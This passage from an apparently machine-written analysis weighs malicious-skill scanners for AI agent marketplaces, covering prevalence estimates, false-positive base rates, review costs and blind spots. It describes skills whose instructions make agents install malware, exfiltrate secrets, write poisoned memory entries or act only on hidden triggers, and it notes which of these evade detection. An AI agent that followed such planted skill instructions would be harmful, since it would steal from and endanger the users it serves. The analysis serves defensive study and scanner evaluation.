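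The difficulty remains even when the skill is translated into a program. *SIGIL* (2026), unrelated to Shen and colleagues' system of the same name, presents a compiler that does this translation. The compiled program fixes the order of the steps, but where a step depends on meaning, it calls a model at run time to choose between the possible answers. A solver could follow the program only up to that call.

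An LLM can still propose situations that seem to satisfy a condition, and a test run can check whether they do. SkillSentry works this way, and it should work well for a simple condition such as a date. But a trigger may exist even if the search doesn't find one, whereas the solver for controllers can sometimes prove that no trigger exists.

Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to carry out every branch of a skill's instructions, whether or not its condition holds, much as analysts force the branches of a program to run. Such an agent would expose many dormant payloads without the tester having to guess their triggers. But it would also carry out steps that harmless skills reserve for special cases, such as deleting files when the user asks for it. The tester would then see a deletion that no user had requested, and would have to reread the skill's text to find out whether the skill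 was to blame.

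## What do these rates mean when few skills are malicious?

About half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, but in a large public marketplace the share may be closer to one in 300. Because nearly every skill in the marketplace is harmless, a scanner's false-positive rate matters far more there than on the benchmark.

### How many skills are malicious

In the largest count, the antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026. It found over 3,000 malicious ones, or roughly 0.33%, along with 25,000 that it calls suspicious. The malicious share fell quickly as the collection grew, from an initial 1% (about 600 of 60,000 skills), according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware*.

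These statistics come from ESET's own detection systems, so they give the share of skills that ESET detected as malicious, and the true share could be higher or lower. Missed attacks make the figure too low. *After the Party* (2026) checked scanners on the OpenClaw registry against a set of adjudicated verdicts and found that their recall ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%. If ESET's recall were in that range and all its detections were correct, between 4,900 and 13,800 of the 900,000 skills would be malicious (0.5% to 1.5%). False alarms make the figure too high. If ESET mislabelled one harmless skill in 1,000 as malicious, about 900 of its 3,000 detections would be mistakes.

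Other counts vary widely, partly because they cover different collections.

- *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists 206 skills with a malicious verdict among 67,453 on the ClawHub marketplace (0.31%), though it does not set out to estimate prevalence.
- Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills (1.9%).
- VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 (18.5%). These are skills that somebody submitted for analysis, and people often submit files because they already suspect them.

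The share of skills that are malicious also depends on how "malicious" is defined. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, but an author can introduce such an issue through carelessness.

### A marketplace of 300,000 skills

Suppose a marketplace has 300,000 skills and 1,000 of them are malicious, about the share ESET reported. At its MalSkillBench rates, Cisco's scanner with its LLM would catch 927 of the malicious skills. It flagged 1,465 of the benchmark's 4,000 benign skills, so it would also flag about 109,500 of the marketplace's 299,000 benign skills. Fewer than one in 100 of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

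VirusTotal flagged only four of the benign skills. In the marketplace, it would catch 216 malicious skills and raise about 300 false alarms, so about 42% of its flags would be correct.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Correct flags, marketplace | Correct flags, MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 984 | 70,000 | 1.4% | 80.5% |
| Cisco with LLM | 927 | 109,500 | 0.8% | 71.4% |
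| AI-Infra-Guard | 866 | 46,300 | 1.8% | 84.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 287 | 6,100 | 4.5% | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 216 | 300 | 42% | 99.5% |

The calculation is simplest in terms of odds:

correct flags / false alarms = (malicious skills / benign skills) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The first fraction on the right is 1/299 here, so a scanner's flags are more likely to be right than wrong only if its recall is more than 299 times its false-positive rate. The ratio is about 2.5 for Cisco's scanner with its LLM and 216 for VirusTotal. Even a scanner that caught every malicious skill would need a false-positive rate below 0.33%, but the lowest rate that Schmotz and colleagues measured for any LLM on clean skills was 1.5%.

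Many of the tests in earlier sections are too small to show whether a reviewer meets this standard. Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer's false-alarm rate is below 0.33% would take about 900 benign skills with no false alarms. Several of the studies used 60 or fewer.

The results also depend on what share of skills is assumed to be malicious. If it were 1.9%, as in Snyk's count, 81% of VirusTotal's flags would be correct, but still only 4.7% of the flags from Cisco's scanner would be.

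VirusTotal's 42% is less certain than the other figures in the table because it is based on only four false alarms. Allowing only for chance, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about a quarter of the measured rate and two and a half times that rate. That would put the share of correct flags between 22% and 73%.

The choice of benign skills probably also makes VirusTotal's false-positive rate look lower than it is. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that ClawHub scans every published skill with VirusTotal and blocks those it finds malicious. Guo and colleagues took their benign skills from ClawHub after that screening, so many of the skills that VirusTotal would have flagged may already have been removed.

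*Context Matters* (2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of the skills on ClawHub. The gap probably exists because VirusTotal provides an LLM analysis as well as antivirus results, and the LLM analysis also warns about skills that are merely suspicious. A marketplace of 300,000 skills that counted every such warning would have 108,600 flags, at most 0.9% of them correct. An operator who wants the low false-alarm rate has to count only the strict verdicts.

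### Triage or automatic blocking

Cisco's scanner with its LLM could work as a first stage of review. It would flag 110,400 skills, of which one in 119 would be malicious, compared with one in 300 before the scan. Among the 189,600 skills it passed, only one in about 2,600 would be malicious. The flagged skills would be too many for people to check, taking 9,200 hours at five minutes each, so the next stage would have to be another automated test. AI-Infra-Guard would flag less than half as many skills but would miss 61 more attacks.

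Automatic blocking with Cisco's scanner would remove more than a third of the harmless skills in the marketplace. VirusTotal's strict verdicts suit blocking much better, because they would remove only one harmless skill in 1,000. Even so, most blocked skills would be harmless, so honest authors would need a quick way to appeal. Blocking would also leave 784 malicious skills in the marketplace, so users shouldn't assume that an unblocked skill is safe. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked.

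The Decoder reports that ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. VirusTotal (2026) describes an agent plugin that is more cautious about blocking. It blocks nothing by default, and with blocking turned on, it stops only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged. The plugin should therefore block few harmless files, but it can't stop a new attack.

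Requiring several scanners to agree is a poor way to get reliable flags when the scanners look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, only 0.69% of skills (about 465) were flagged by all three scanners: VirusTotal, a static scanner and SkillSpector. SkillSpector flagged just 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so at most 14 of those 465 (3%) had a malicious verdict. The marketplace's verdicts are not ground truth, but this result gives little reason to block a skill just because all three scanners flag it.

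### How the sample changes the ranking

The marketplace example assumes that its 1,000 malicious skills resemble those in MalSkillBench, most of which a language model wrote. Guo and colleagues also scored the scanners on only the 703 skills that real attackers published, and some results changed a lot.

| Scanner | Recall, full benchmark | Recall, 703 real skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco with LLM | 92.7% | 98.2% |
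| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal overtakes AI-Infra-Guard on the real skills because 609 of them (86.6%) deliver malware, usually by telling the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but only seven of the 66 skills that steal data or credentials or gain extra privileges.

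Guo and colleagues write that Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal lead on the real skills. But their figures for separate behaviours show that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 (92%), more than VirusTotal did. Even so, VirusTotal's position changes a lot.

The 703 skills provide much less evidence than 703 independent samples would, because two accounts published 569 of them (81%). A scanner that recognises one attacker's template therefore gets credit for hundreds of detections. The researchers added to this concentration by starting from public reports of malicious skills and then collecting others by the same accounts. VirusTotal may also have an advantage, because it had publicised one account with more than 300 infected skills. Antivirus companies add known malware to their databases once a campaign becomes public, so old samples are easier to catch than new ones.

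If the 1,000 malicious skills in the marketplace had the same mix of attacks as these 703, VirusTotal would catch 879 of them, and 75% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags from Cisco's scanner would rise only from 0.84% to 0.89%, because nearly all its flags are false alarms regardless of the mix.

### How common are conditional and chained attacks?

Neither part of MalSkillBench can answer this. Guo and colleagues chose how many skills of each type to generate, so the number of attacks split between instructions and scripts (568) reflects their plan, not what attackers do. The short runtime test also tended to exclude instructions that wait before acting. The real skills come from a few attackers whose campaigns had already been discovered. Dormant attacks are less likely to cause visible harm, so they are less likely to be included in such a collection.

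The October 2026 analysis by VirusTotal covers more malicious skills, 6,637 in total. In 62% of them, the payload is entirely plain-language instructions, with no malicious code. In 90 skills (1.4%), instructions were placed where a person reading the skill would probably not see them, a count VirusTotal describes as a lower bound. VirusTotal gives no count of instructions that wait for a condition or of attacks that need several steps.

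Some malicious skills tell the agent to store entries in its memory, where they can influence later sessions. VirusTotal did not count these because legitimate skills also refer to memory files, and simple rules could not reliably tell the two apart. Counting conditional attacks would be at least as difficult, since nearly every harmless skill contains conditions.

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* comes closest to counting multi-stage attack chains, such as reading a secret and then sending it to an outside address. It compared what 49,943 skills on the OpenClaw registry declare with what their code and instructions do, and classified 2,490 of them (5.0%) as containing such chains. Each chain is within a single skill, and Unit 42 describes these results as a classifier's predictions, not confirmed attacks.

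A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills would produce about 2,500 such results even if the registry contained no chains. The figure is also 15 times the share of skills that ESET found malicious for any reason. It is best read as an estimate of how many skills need review. ESET also reports skills that look harmless at first and turn malicious two or more stages later, but doesn't say how many.

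### What a review costs

Cheap triage keeps most skills away from the expensive stages of a review. Hou and Yang give a formula for the average cost per skill in SkillSieve, which runs static checks first, then four LLM questions, then a jury of models:

E[C] = c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃)

The three stages cost c₁, c₂ and c₃. A skill reaches the LLM questions with probability p₂ and then goes on to the jury with probability p₃. The static checks cost almost nothing, and the 14% of skills that reach the LLM questions cost about $0.04 each from then on. The average cost per skill is therefore 0.14 × $0.04 = $0.0056, which Hou and Yang round to $0.006.

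For 300,000 skills, that comes to about $1,800. Hou and Yang estimate that having a single LLM read a skill costs about $0.01, which would come to $3,000 for all of them. At the prices Kim and colleagues report, GPT-5.4 would cost $8,400, while the cheaper model that Etteib and colleagues used to read whole skills would cost about $170.

People's time is likely to cost far more than any of these. At the rates Hou and Yang measured in their test of the full pipeline, SkillSieve would flag about 5,400 skills in the marketplace, and about 17% of the flags would be right. If it costs $5 for a person to check one flagged skill, checking them all would cost $27,000, or 15 times the LLM bill. Checking every flag from Cisco's scanner would cost about $550,000. (SkillSieve's actual number of false alarms might be lower, since its static checks found the benign skills in the test suspicious more than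 twice as often as skills in the whole ClawHub archive.)

Some ways of reducing LLM calls therefore save too little money to justify the extra false alarms. Hou and Yang tried a shortcut in which a trained classifier flags the skills that look most obviously malicious, without sending them to the LLMs. It reduced LLM calls by 32% and did not change recall, but it added two false alarms among the test's 335 benign skills. In the marketplace, it would save about $580 and cause about 1,800 more false alarms, a saving of only 32 cents per extra false alarm. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the shortcut would have to do much better to save more money than it costs.

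### What cheap triage does to rare attacks

SkillSieve's static checks alone decide the verdict for 86% of skills. If they miss a rare kind of attack, average recall will barely change. Suppose that 2% of the malicious skills, or 20 of the 1,000, wait for a kind of trigger that the static rules do not cover. (The share of real skills in MalSkillBench that attack the agent's goals or instructions was similar, at 1.7%.) If the static checks pass half of those 20 as safe, recall for that kind of attack can't exceed 50%, but overall recall falls by at most one percentage point.

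A small test set may not contain the rare kind. If that kind makes up 2% of malicious skills, the chance that 55 randomly chosen ones include none of it is 0.98⁵⁵, or about 33%. Collecting 50 examples, still a modest number for measuring recall, would take about 2,500 malicious skills. Attackers can also notice which kinds evade detection, so a kind that is rare today may become common.

A marketplace could look for such misses by sending a random sample of the passed skills to the LLM stages, but it would find few. If the static checks had missed 50 malicious skills among the 258,000 they passed, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two of them and cost $400 to review. Reviewing all 258,000 at $0.04 each would cost about $10,300, which a large marketplace could afford. False alarms would again cost more. Each percentage point in the LLM stages' false-positive rate on these skills would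 add about 2,600 alarms. Checking those at $5 each would cost about $13,000, and the full review would find at most 50 malicious skills.
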